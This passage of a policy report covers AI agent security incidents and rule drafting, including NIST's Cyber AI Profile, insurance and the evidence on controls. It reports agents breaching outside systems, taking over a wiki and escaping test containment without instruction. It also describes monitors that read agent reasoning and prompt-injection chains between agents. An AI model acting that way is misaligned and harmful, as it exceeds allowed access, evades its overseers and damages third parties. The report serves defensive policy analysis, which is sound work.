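| Medicare portal | A server that ran strangers' commands | Yes | Input checks and security testing |
| AISI's test | Open internet access | Yes | Limits on outgoing traffic |
| Deleted customer files | Permission to delete | Yes | Least privilege and backups |
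| Anthropic's business systems | Flaws in suppliers' software | No, people directed it | Supplier checks |

An existing rule applied in every row, at least in part. That supports the view that most conventional controls carry over. It doesn't show that the rules would have been enough, because hindsight makes it easy to find a rule that fits. For example, no patch existed for the previously unknown flaws at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

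### Why nobody can count the incidents

It would be useful to know whether incidents like these are becoming more common, but the available totals measure different things:

| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's disclosures | Cases that OpenAI decided to publish | 19 |
| *Documented AI Agent Incidents* | Cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention | 44 |
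| OWASP's 2026 data | Classifiable records of flaws and AI harms | 6,639 |
| Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* | Incidents under investigation by OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers | Tens of thousands |

**There is no agreed definition of an AI incident.** AISI's July test could count as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at NIST's workshop in May, proposed two categories of incident, attacks on AI systems and harm caused by their use or malfunction. The division is sensible, but the working definitions have different thresholds. An attack qualifies if it "actually or imminently jeopardizes" a system, while a malfunction must have caused harm. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from its agents, so a serious near miss might not count under these definitions.

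OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed its part in it within days. But when other agents took over DseWiki, a German programming forum, OpenAI classed that as "misalignment", meaning behaviour its developers hadn't intended. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying it hadn't disclosed the takeover because the case was similar to others it had already shared. SiliconANGLE reports that, by OpenAI's own account, neither the company nor the industry had a standard for reporting such cases.

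**Reporting is mostly voluntary.** OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September, commits the company to track, investigate and disclose cases, a stronger commitment than the wiki's users had in the summer. But a company that publishes 19 cases will look worse than one that publishes none, whatever happened at either. The number of published cases can also rise because a company has started looking for them.

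**The public databases depend on the press.** The OECD runs a monitor that collects news stories about AI and uses AI to summarise and classify them. At least three of its entries come out of the Hugging Face breach:

- *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), on the breach and OpenAI's wider investigation
- *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), which combines the breach with the wiki takeover
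- *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026), on a bill that followed

Anyone who adds up the entries will count one breach three times. The same monitor also has an entry for a ChatGPT file upload outage that lasted about four hours and caused only inconvenience (OECD, 2026). The AI Incident Database, a separate collection, dates the Medicare breach to 18 June, while Australian records put it early on 19 June. Time zones probably explain the difference, but software that matches records by date could treat the breach as two events.

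Press reports rarely explain why an agent did something. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public data usually leave out the agent's written reasoning and its browsing history, which can be sensitive. Without these records, an investigator may be unable to tell a planted instruction from a misunderstood request, though the two need different controls.

**Nobody knows how many systems are in use, so incident counts can't be turned into rates.** Neil Thompson of MIT, in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, showed the workshop that related incidents in the AI Incident Database are growing rapidly, but warned that most harms from AI go unreported. If recorded incidents rose from 10 to 40 in a year while the number of agents in use rose from 1,000 to 10,000, the count would quadruple but the rate would fall from 1% to 0.4%. OpenAI's billions of reviewed runs can't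 replace a count of agents in use, because many of those runs had no way of harming anyone outside the company.

**Vulnerability records are poorly suited to model behaviour.** A CVE record works best for a distinct flaw in identifiable versions of a product that a fix can remove. EchoLeak could be given a CVE number because it used a specific route through Copilot that Microsoft could close, although customers had nothing to install. A model that sometimes deletes the wrong database has no faulty line of code to identify. Researchers who relied on CVE records would therefore see plenty of flaws like Langflow's but hardly any behaviour like GPT-5.6's.

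### Lessons from aviation and cybersecurity

At the workshop, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute compared AI incident reporting with the older systems in aviation and cybersecurity. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), she describes how aviation authorities systematically collect and investigate reports that cover the whole timeline of a flight and can be anonymized. Cybersecurity has a numbering system for vulnerabilities, a shared vocabulary and some legal duties to report.

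Turri suggested a mandatory federal repository, an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers, and links between incident reports and registries of AI systems. The registries might matter most for the evidence, because they could supply part of the missing count of deployed systems. An analyst could then compare registered systems that had an incident with those that didn't. But existing registries cover mainly government systems, so most commercial assistants would still be missing.

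Aviation also has two advantages that a reporting law can't give AI. Airlines know how many flights they operate, and crashes are hard to overlook. But an AI assistant can leak a contract without anyone noticing, and OpenAI missed some of its agents' intrusions for months. Compulsory reporting would miss incidents like these for as long as they went undetected.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, was more cautious about mandates. Its presentation *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separated the continuous exchange of warnings between companies from formal notices to a regulator. Companies might share less if sharing a warning could trigger a legal duty to report. The forum also argued against deadlines too short for thorough analysis.

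The first point is a good reason to write reporting laws carefully. The second is less persuasive, because a law can require a brief first notice and a full analysis later. OpenAI's email to the Australian agency briefly described the flaw and offered further evidence, which was enough for the agency to start work. The forum's members are also the companies that would have to report.

NIST published its report on the workshop, IR 8621, in November. It lists unfinished work on monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing. NIST also expects to update its general incident guidance, SP 800-61, whose current edition (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) covers all kinds of cybersecurity incidents. IR 8621 usefully shows what practitioners think is missing, but it doesn't supply the incident rates or tests of controls that would fill the gap.

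### What insurers do about AI

Insurers have to price risks, so their decisions are a fair test of how well anyone understands those risks. The insurance industry is both preparing to exclude AI risks and selling cover for them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a much wider exclusion for several types of management and professional cover. But Munich Re has sold cover for the performance of AI models since 2018, and the startup Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for companies whose AI tools fail to perform as promised.

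An insurer may exclude a risk because it can't calculate a price, not because it expects large losses. To set a price, it needs to know how often losses occur, how much they cost and whether they occur together. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance of a claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100, and rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. But if all the customers use the same model, and the only danger is a single flaw with a 1% chance of appearing that year, the insurer will usually have no claims and occasionally have 10,000. Both cases average 100 claims a year, but the second could bankrupt the insurer.

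Real portfolios lie between these extremes, and nobody has enough experience to say where. An insurer can limit the danger by capping the total it will pay for one event, or by insuring customers that use different model providers.

Some companies combine insurance with certification. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in 2025, publishes AIUC-1, a standard for agents, and links audits against it to insurance. This arrangement is promising because an insurer that accepts a worthless certificate will eventually lose money on claims. For now, a certificate shows only that an agent passed an audit and some tests. To show that certified agents cause fewer losses, the insurer would need to compare claims involving certified and uncertified agents that do similar jobs.

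No insurer seems to have published such a comparison, or one for any AI-specific control. Detecting even a halving of claims would again take roughly 60 to 70 cases in total. Many AI losses will also be claimed as other kinds of loss. A company whose assistant leaks customer records will probably claim for a data breach, and unless the claims form includes a question about AI, the insurer may never learn how the leak happened. Insurers started selling cyber policies in the late 1990s, and useful studies of their claims appeared about 25 years later. Useful data on AI claims could come sooner, since insurers now know what to ask, but by this test the rules for generative AI are still immature.

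### Evidence about particular controls

The incidents leave little doubt that the threats are real. Outsiders have hijacked an agent with planted text, and agents have attacked outside organisations without anyone telling them to. Field evidence about AI-specific controls is scarce and inconclusive, and most of it comes from the organisations that had the incidents.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during this kind of task. ChatGPT's ordinary safeguards, its system prompt and surrounding software, could reduce attacks more than a hundredfold. This suggests that customers face much less danger than the breach implies. But OpenAI ran the test in its own laboratory, after the breach, on a type of behaviour it already knew about.

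OpenAI also concluded that its present monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had studied the incident to make its monitors better at spotting such behaviour, so testing them on the same incident may overstate how well they work. The case for this kind of monitoring is still fairly good, because some agents wrote plainly that their actions were unauthorised, though a future agent might not do so.

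Neither result makes it safe to rely on a model's good behaviour. In October, AISI (2026) examined how alignment failures, in which a model does not reliably act as intended, had contributed to AISI's July incident. AISI still holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Some of the most visible successes came from older controls. A person reviewing code stopped the attack on the software project, and general security monitoring exposed the agents at both AISI and OpenAI. These cases don't show how often such controls succeed, because an incident that reviewers and monitors both miss may never become public. AISI added that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on somebody being vigilant.

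Some suppliers probably already hold the data for a better test. A company that sells an email assistant to thousands of customers knows which of them require approval before the assistant emails anyone outside their organization. It could compare confirmed leaks among customers that require approval and those that don't, adjust for size and industry, and publish the result even if the approval step made no difference.

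## How rules are written when the risks are uncertain

People who write rules for AI agents have to do so without waiting for suppliers to publish such comparisons, and without knowing which attacks will matter in three years or how well any control will stop them. So they usually leave something, such as the method, the amount or the date, for somebody else to settle.

### Drafting techniques and their costs

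One technique is to name an outcome and let the organisation choose the method. One outcome in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is that an organisation manages "identities and credentials for authorized users, services, and hardware", with no mention of passwords, tokens or any product. The clause still covers AI agents, because an agent is a kind of service. But two auditors could disagree about whether a company that lets forty agents share one account is "managing" their identities. A clause that required a separate account for each agent would settle the question, but it would have to change if separate accounts stopped being the right answer.

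Some rules use qualifiers instead of specifying how much security they require. The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, and its Article 8 requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". This wording can cover many different systems, and the requirement becomes stricter as defences improve, without an amendment. But a company may not learn what "appropriate" meant until a regulator or court decides, perhaps after a breach. The state of the art is also a weak guide, because most of the 12 published defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked failed more than 90% of the time. Under NIST's framework, organisations should manage access "commensurate with the assessed risk", so an organisation that underestimates its risk also lowers its own requirement.

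Drafters can also build on an existing catalogue. In the draft Cyber AI Profile, the entry on identities and credentials points to 14 controls in SP 800-53, the federal catalogue. Security staff already know these controls, and auditors have procedures for assessing them. But a rule built this way also carries over the catalogue's assumptions about who will use it. NIST told participants in April that the method behind its control overlays assumes an organisation already has a security programme, an explicit risk tolerance and a process for monitoring its controls. A small organisation, such as a dental practice with a booking chatbot, may have none of these.

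Some clauses assume that a safeguard will fail and require the organisation to keep operating when it does. In their draft, Megas and colleagues warn that AI output is unpredictable and ask that "guardrails and backup plans are established and implemented". Such a clause is well suited to prompt injection because it doesn't depend on predicting the attack, although a backup plan doesn't help if a salary file is leaked. The plan can also be a document that nobody has read. A drafter could address this by requiring a rehearsal, in which the company switches its assistant off for a day and checks whether invoices still go out.

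Numerical thresholds, such as China's pass marks, are easy to enforce but hard to justify. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that computing power can be a poor proxy for risk, but defend such thresholds because governments can't yet evaluate AI systems well enough to use anything better. They add that when a threshold only triggers a duty to register a model, a badly chosen number means a little extra paperwork for some companies. That is a good argument for registers of very large models, but it doesn't help much with deployed systems, where a small model with access to a bank account can do more damage than a huge one without tools.

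Voluntary guidance can be published sooner, and its mistakes do less harm. NIST, NSA and CISA issued their ten voluntary practices in October even though they expected new technical solutions to keep changing how organisations carry them out. But careless organisations can ignore voluntary advice, and the advice may not stay voluntary in practice. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, expects that the Cyber AI Profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and people who sue after a breach. A court might then treat a tentative suggestion as the standard of reasonable care.

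Finally, a rule can include a date for its own review. The draft Profile recommends that organisations re-evaluate their tolerance for AI risk "on a frequent basis", but a company that does so every three years could claim to comply. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is more exact and requires the European Commission to report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. Anyone can check whether the report appears, but four years is a long time in this field, and a review date doesn't ensure that the reviewers will have any data. An expiry date is stronger, because the clause lapses unless somebody makes a case for keeping it. That would counter the build-up of security rules that Herley described, but a useful clause could be lost through neglect.

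### NIST's proposal to drop its priority levels

The December 2025 draft of the Cyber AI Profile rates each of the 106 outcomes in NIST's framework for three purposes: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Outcomes rated 1 are high priority, to be addressed first as resources allow, and those rated 2 come next. Outcomes rated 3, "foundational", are generally important but less urgent. Megas and colleagues call the rating process "a subjective exercise" based on observations in the field, expert judgement or both.

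Reviewers found the ratings unclear. They asked how NIST had chosen them and why the same outcome could have different priorities for different purposes. "Foundational" was an unlucky choice of word, since builders start with the foundations and NIST was using it for the work that could wait. In April 2026, NIST put forward four options, and it showed participants the entry on identities and credentials under each:

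| Option | Securing AI | Using AI for defence | Resisting AI-enabled attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep three levels, with clearer definitions | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2. Add a fourth level for work to do before anything else | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3. Show how far AI considerations differ from traditional ones | Minimal | Significant | Substantial |
| 4. Remove the priorities (NIST's preference) | No rating | No rating | No rating |

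The sample ratings look like placeholders, because under the third option the label "Substantial" appears above text saying that standard cybersecurity practices apply. That option also does not measure urgency. For example, NIST notes that encrypting a model's weights is no different from encrypting other stored data, but a company whose weights are unencrypted should probably encrypt them soon.

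NIST removed the priorities partly because AI is changing quickly, and what is a priority today may soon be normal business practice. It also had practical reasons. A hospital and a shop need different priorities, and a company that uses two NIST profiles could find that their ratings conflict. A low rating could also make it harder for a security team to get money for something critical in its own organisation. Two earlier technology profiles, on satellite navigation and timing and on hybrid satellite networks, have no priorities either.

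Priorities will become dated, but so will much of the document, including the considerations that would remain without them. The draft repeatedly cites a threat report from 2025. A priority at least commits NIST to a judgement, which gives readers more to check against later incidents. If NIST rated identities as urgent and most incidents over the next two years came from elsewhere, readers could point out the mistake.

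Without NIST's priority ratings as a starting point, a firm with one security specialist would have to rank 106 outcomes itself, with less expertise than NIST has. NIST replies that the explanations and references will still help organisations set priorities, but in the draft these fill about 70 pages of tables. The specialist would also be unable to cite a high NIST rating in support of a budget request, although a low rating can undermine one.

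Participants at the January workshop asked for things that are hard to combine. According to NIST, they wanted guidelines that weren't too specific, so that the Profile would remain usable, but also use cases, examples and help with implementation, especially for smaller or overwhelmed organisations. The abstract of *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists both the Profile's stability over time and ideas for specific guidance among the themes.

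NIST would need two documents to fully satisfy both requests. It could keep the Profile free of priorities and publish them in a separate, dated annex, with a new edition each year and possibly separate lists for different kinds of organisation. If NIST removes the priorities without replacing them, the loss to small organisations will probably outweigh the gain in stability for everyone. The decision may not be final. In November 2026, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and showed no later draft.

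### What "good" means for a particular system

The draft doesn't define AI either, again because Megas and colleagues wanted it to stay flexible. Their examples of AI include language models, search engines and rules that people write by hand. Because the scope is broad and the outcomes are broadly worded, a team has very little to measure its own system against.

Jason Stanley, in *Thoughts on NIST's Draft Cybersecurity Framework Profile for AI*, makes this criticism while supporting NIST's decision to avoid prescribing technology. Stanley's point is that teams still need a way to work out what "good" means for the system they have. The proposed remedy is an annex with five common types of deployment:

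| Type of system | Where the risk concentrates | What the rules should emphasise |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that searches internal documents | Planted instructions and leaks through the documents it retrieves | Access limits and leak prevention |
| Copilot that acts through tools | Broad permissions and irreversible actions | Authorisation and logging of each action |
| Assistant connected to the web | Hostile content that shapes its decisions | Isolation of outside content |
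| Helper that writes or runs code | Code that runs near secrets or can reach the network | Isolated execution and restricted connections |
| System that works through many steps | Errors and planted text that build up over time | Authorisation at each step, and a way to stop it |

Stanley defines the types by facts that matter for security: what the system can read and change, which identities it holds, whether it takes in untrusted content, and whether it remembers anything between steps. A developer can establish these facts without knowing what the next generation of models will look like. Stanley also wants suppliers to describe the attacker they assumed in testing, the criteria for passing, and the changes that would invalidate the results, rather than just state that tests took place.

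Stanley answers the objection that it's too early to classify such a fast-changing field by citing the levels of driving automation from SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineers. SAE introduced the levels while the technology was developing rapidly and has revised them since. They gave regulators and buyers a shared vocabulary. This is a fair reply to the claim that early categories are useless, although a shared vocabulary doesn't by itself make anything safer.

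A bigger difficulty is that real systems belong to several types at once. Priya's assistant belongs to two because it searches files and drafts emails, and it would belong to a third if the company let it browse the web. Stanley would have suppliers declare every type that applies and explain how they interact. But the danger often comes from the combination, as when an assistant reads strangers' messages and can also send files. The questions that define the types may therefore be more useful than the five names. For example, a rule could require an approval step for any system that both takes in untrusted content and can change something outside itself.

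Some industry groups also want more general language. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Coalition, Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile* reports that the coalition asked for more emphasis on high-level governance objectives, in addition to specific controls, and for clearer treatment of agents. A company with a large security department can translate such objectives into settings and procedures, but smaller companies would have to pay somebody to do it.

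### The dispute about acting before the evidence is in

Anyone who uses these techniques assumes that now is the time to write the rule. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why the timing is difficult. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

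The first argument for acting early is that harm may come before proof. Casper and colleagues add that the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are hard to measure. For example, after Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Casper and colleagues also warn against trusting a clean record. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight, by the calculation used earlier for 300 deployments.

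Opponents reply that a lack of evidence can't justify a rule, since people can imagine any number of dangers. Casper and colleagues quote the investor Martin Casado, who would not depart from existing regulation until people understand the risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. They also quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that there are no past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence.

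This reply is somewhat persuasive against rules for hypothetical catastrophes, but less so against security rules for deployed systems. Attackers have already hijacked agents with planted text, so there is no need to wait for proof that the threat exists. It is still unclear which controls reduce the harm, and waiting for evidence on that is easier to defend than waiting for the first serious incident.

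Another argument for acting early is that practices become harder to change as they become established. A company that gives its first ten agents employees' logins can correct that in an afternoon. Once it has 400 agents, and other software depends on those logins, correcting it is a major project. The argument is weaker for models, because software is easier to change than roads or power stations, and suppliers replace models every few months. Accounts, connections and habits last longer, so the case for early rules is stronger for permissions than for filters.

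One reason to wait, or to keep rules light, is that wrong rules persist. NIST took 14 years to withdraw its password advice. Keeping rules light doesn't fully solve this problem, because that advice was only guidance for federal agencies, and other organisations copied it without any law requiring them to. Waiting doesn't fully solve it either. If no official rule exists, companies will copy a supplier's default settings or each other, and nobody will be responsible for correcting mistakes.

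Premature rules can also divert effort. If a security team spends 30 of its 100 hours a month on AI compliance forms, it has 30 fewer for installing patches, which have much better evidence behind them. How much effort a rule diverts depends on what it requires. Removing an agent's access to payroll takes a few minutes, while a yearly audit of every prompt could take someone weeks.

The last worry is that rules reward paperwork, because auditors can count documents more easily than they can judge security. This is a problem for Casper and colleagues' main proposal, which relies heavily on documents. They distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers can do with AI systems, from *process* rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can justify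 postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule helps to produce the missing understanding.

Casper and colleagues answer the complaint about burdens by arguing that process rules usually cost less than substantive ones, and that large developers have already promised to do much of the work. This is persuasive for the companies they have in mind, which build the most advanced systems, but less so for a 20-person company that has bought a chatbot. A substantive rule that limits the chatbot's permissions may cost that company less than a process rule that requires a report on the chatbot.

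The dispute is also about motives. Casper and colleagues point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. That is a reason to check who is asking for delay, but companies that sell AI security products have an interest in early rules. Neither fact shows whether a given rule works. Industry is also divided on whether to wait. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Cybersecurity Coalition told NIST that standards for agents must come early and change often, because static frameworks will struggle to keep up. The Coalition was asking for technology-neutral guidance, which is easier to revise than a law.

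### Rules that generate evidence

Even before anyone knows whether a rule's safeguards work, the rule can be useful if it makes organisations collect the data needed to find out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends several policies of this kind. It contrasts AI with medicine, where policy can often rely on randomised trials. Because the science of AI is immature, the report accepts as evidence any systematic analysis that pays attention to new research and its context. This is a reasonable start, provided that later rules must meet a higher standard.

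Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for producing evidence, including independent risk assessments, reports on how people use a system after release, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reporting. When they compared six countries and the EU in February 2025, only the EU had enacted requirements for incident reporting or post-release monitoring reports.

They also explain why these duties should be compulsory. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent can use the documents in court. A company that investigates its own product may therefore be worse off than one that doesn't. If every company has to keep the same records, companies gain much less by staying ignorant, and courts can compare their precautions.

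Such a rule might require large suppliers to publish a yearly comparison of confirmed leaks among customers with and without the approval step on outgoing mail. These suppliers have enough customers to detect even a drop in the leak rate from 2% to 1%.

Careful customers would still be more likely to switch the step on and to notice a leak. A regulator could reduce the first problem by phasing in the requirement and using a lottery to decide which companies start in January and which in July. Some companies would complain about unequal treatment, but the difference would last only six months.

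The rule should also state in advance what will happen once the data are in. For example, it could say that the approval requirement lapses after three years unless customers with the approval step have had measurably fewer leaks than those without it. People who disagree about the likely result can still agree to that condition. It would also give reviewers a better reason to read the reports.

### One requirement in four forms

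Suppose a committee wants to limit what agents can do with a company's money. Its members are thinking of planted instructions in emails, and they have never heard of an attack that passes from one agent to another. They consider four versions of the rule:

| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Method | An agent that reads messages from outside the organisation shall have no access to payment systems. |
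| Outcome | Agents shall carry out only tasks that an authorised person has given them. |
| Qualifier | An agent's permissions shall be appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art. |
| Survivable failure | If an attacker takes control of an agent, the loss shall stay below a limit that the organisation has set in advance. |

A year later, a company has two agents. The first reads suppliers' emails and adds jobs to a shared list. The second works through the list and pays invoices without ever seeing an email. An attacker's email makes the first agent add a false invoice, and the second agent pays it. OpenAI's agents passed each other messages in a similar way before the Hugging Face breach.

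The method rule fails completely, even though the company has followed it: the agent that reads outside messages can't make payments. The company may even have split the work between two agents to comply. The rule was still the easiest of the four to audit, and it would have stopped the attack the committee had in mind.

The outcome rule covers the new attack, since no authorised person asked for the payment. But it mainly helps to assign blame afterwards. An auditor who visited the month before the attack could not have said whether the company complied, and the company could not tell from the wording what to change.

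With the qualifier "appropriate", the answer depends on the date. Before anyone had described attacks between agents, the company could argue that its permissions were appropriate. That argument gets weaker as official lists of attacks grow. For example, NIST's November draft classification of attacks has a new index for attacks on agents. The requirement would have become stricter without any redrafting, but the company could fairly ask when its permissions stopped being appropriate.

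The rule on survivable failure does best here. Suppose the company has set its limit at £5,000, and its bank caps the second agent's payments at £500 a day. If somebody checks the payments once a week, the attacker can take at most £3,500, however the false invoice got onto the list. An auditor can verify the bank's cap and the weekly check before anything goes wrong.

Even under this version, if 40 agents with the same £500 daily limit read the same list, one false entry could cost the company £140,000 in a week without any agent breaking the rule. The committee should have set a combined limit for all the agents that one attacker could reach. For secrets, a plain ban on access is better, because nobody can cap the damage from a leaked file at £500.

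The committee could make the fourth version the requirement and put the first underneath it, in a dated list of methods that small companies can follow. After this attack, it would add to the list that an agent with access to payments may take jobs only from a person. The requirement itself could stay the same, apart from the correction for several agents.

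## How the rules change as experience accumulates

The committee can correct its payment rule only if it learns about the false invoice in enough detail to see that one agent passed the job to another. The company has to report the loss, and analysts have to find the cause. Then drafters change the text, outsiders comment on it, a standards body publishes it, and other companies apply it.

### From an event to a changed rule

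| Stage | Recent example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Report | OpenAI tells an Australian agency about the Medicare breach | 83 days |
| Analysis | NIST publishes the findings of its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents | 5½ months |
| Draft | NIST works on its control overlays after the concept paper | Over 15 months so far |
| Consultation | NIST collects comments on its new classification of attacks | 39 days |
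| Approval | A proposed US rule on incident reporting reaches White House review | 2½ years |
| Adoption | National bodies withdraw standards that conflict with EN 304 223 | Up to 10 months |

The formal comment period looks like a small part of the delay, although these examples come from different rules, so their times don't add up to the total for any one rule. The US reporting rule spent most of its two and a half years in the stage after the comments came in. Many of those comments were requests for a narrower scope and less paperwork (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

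The delay continues after publication. At the May workshop, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services warned that organisations are deploying AI systems faster than they update their incident response plans, according to the talk summary NIST (2026) published.

Information is also lost before, during and after the drafting of a rule. Suppose planted instructions cause 100 incidents in a year. If companies notice 40 of them, report half of those, and have kept the prompts in a quarter of the reported cases, the drafters can establish the cause of only five. They lose more detail when they write the rule. "Limit each agent's permissions" might come from a case in which an agent that held publishing keys read a stranger's bug report, but a reader can't tell from the rule alone which permissions mattered. A company that adopts a voluntary rule usually has no duty to tell the drafters whether the rule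 helped.

### Four rules and the reasons they changed

| Rule | Versions | Main change | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's classification of attacks | January 2024, March 2025, draft in November 2026 | More on generative AI, then on agents | Research |
| OWASP's list for language models | August 2023, November 2024, August 2026 | New, merged and reordered entries | Votes, with incident records added in 2026 |
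| ETSI's baseline | April and December 2025 | Formal status | Standards procedure |
| Authorization in the Model Context Protocol | March, June and November 2025 | Who issues tokens and who checks them | Developers' complaints and analysis of possible attacks |

NIST's classification follows the research literature. Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in February 2023, and NIST included it in the January 2024 edition. The March 2025 edition reorganised the material on generative AI, discussed the security of agents and gave each attack an identifier. The November 2026 draft concentrates on agents. NIST says it based the draft on a literature review, conversations with experts and its own research. Some of those experts probably had deployed systems in mind, but a reader can't tell which changes came from incidents and which from laboratory research.

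In its second edition, OWASP dropped insecure plugin design and model theft as separate entries and moved much of their content into broader ones. Because the list has only ten places, each new entry must replace an old one, which is a crude limit on the accumulation of rules that Herley describes. Excessive agency has risen with each edition, from eighth to sixth to third, as companies have given models more tools.

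Both NIST and OWASP took longer over their latest revision than over the one before. NIST took 14 months between its first two editions and another 20 to reach a draft of the third. OWASP's intervals were 15 and 21 months. The extra time may have improved the evidence, at least for OWASP, whose third edition used incident records.

ETSI's baseline became a European Standard eight months after it came out as a specification. Its title and number of principles stayed the same, and the main change was that national standards bodies had voted on the text. They started considering it after five months, which was too soon for anyone to have measured the specification's effect.

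Some of the specification's references were out of date when it appeared. ETSI cites the first edition of NIST's classification, which NIST had replaced three weeks earlier. ETSI also states that only the cited version of a dated reference applies. Another reference is to a 2023 trial version of OpenAI's framework for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a new version on 15 April 2025, the day ETSI completed its work.

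The rules for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to tools, have changed fastest. Anthropic released the first version in November 2024 with no authorization rules. The March 2025 version added them, but the server that offered a tool was expected to issue access tokens as well as check them. Developers complained that this was hard to fit with the systems companies already had for issuing tokens. In June the maintainers changed the rules so that a tool's server only had to check tokens that another system had issued.

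The June version also blocked a possible attack. Suppose Priya's assistant uses a calendar tool and a weather tool, and a criminal runs the weather tool. If a token doesn't specify which tool it is for, the criminal can take the token the assistant sends to the weather tool and try it on the calendar. Under the June rules, the assistant has to name the tool's server when it requests a token, and each server has to reject tokens meant for another.

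In November 2025, the maintainers changed the preferred way for an unfamiliar application to identify itself. Developers who had implemented the March version's recommendations therefore had to revise their work twice within a year.

MCP's maintainers get quick feedback when a connection fails, because users notice the same day, but they may get no complaint when an attacker connects successfully. Rapid revision is therefore good evidence that the rules have become easier to use, but weaker evidence that they have become more secure.

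### NIST's overlays and the growth of AI capabilities

NIST's control overlays have moved much more slowly. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST to Release New AI Cybersecurity Guidance as Federal Use Expands* (2025) quotes a NIST researcher who expected an overlay "over the next six months to a year". The later dates moved several times:

| Date | Position |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | NIST's researcher expects an overlay by June 2026 at the latest |
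| August 2025 | NIST publishes a concept paper, and then aims for a first public draft in early fiscal year 2026, which began that October |
| January 2026 | NIST publishes an outline for predictive AI and asks for comments by 13 February |
| May 2026 | NIST expects a draft for predictive AI in the summer and one for agents by early autumn |
| October 2026 | NIST renames the project |
| Early December 2026 | The project page lists no draft later than the January outline |

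The May dates come from Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the NIST group responsible for the work. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reports that she planned to issue the drafts one after another, so that lessons from each could improve the next, and to finish by 2027. This is a sensible way to learn, but a delay to the first draft can hold up all the others. NIST put agents in the last of four planned volumes, although more than 500 responses to a government request for information on agent security were available to inform it. The first draft is about a year behind its original target, and the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, gives no reason for the delay.

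While NIST worked on its first overlay, the tasks that AI agents could complete became roughly twenty times as long. This estimate is based on measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on mainly software tasks. About 15.5 months passed between the concept paper and the start of December 2026. That is about 4.3 doublings, which multiplies the length by about 20.

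The factor of twenty is approximate. METR put the length at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours in November 2026. That would be 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of about 13 over the same 15.5 months. This estimate is also approximate, because the newer figure comes from harder tasks.

Danger also doesn't increase in proportion to task length. An agent that can work for 27 hours still can't open the payroll folder if its account has no access and the file server works properly. The first overlay covers predictive AI, and METR's tasks measure something different. Organisations can meanwhile use the existing federal catalogue of controls. NIST's January outline added explanations to its sample controls but did not change the wording of any requirement, so the delay in publishing the missing overlay may matter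 less than it appears to.

The comparison matters most for rules that assume an agent lacks some ability. A test network that was secure enough for agents in August 2025 may not contain agents from December 2026. Drafters could state the assumption in the rule, for example that agents can't find new flaws in the software around them, and review the rule as soon as a test shows the assumption is false.

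### The ten practices of October 2026

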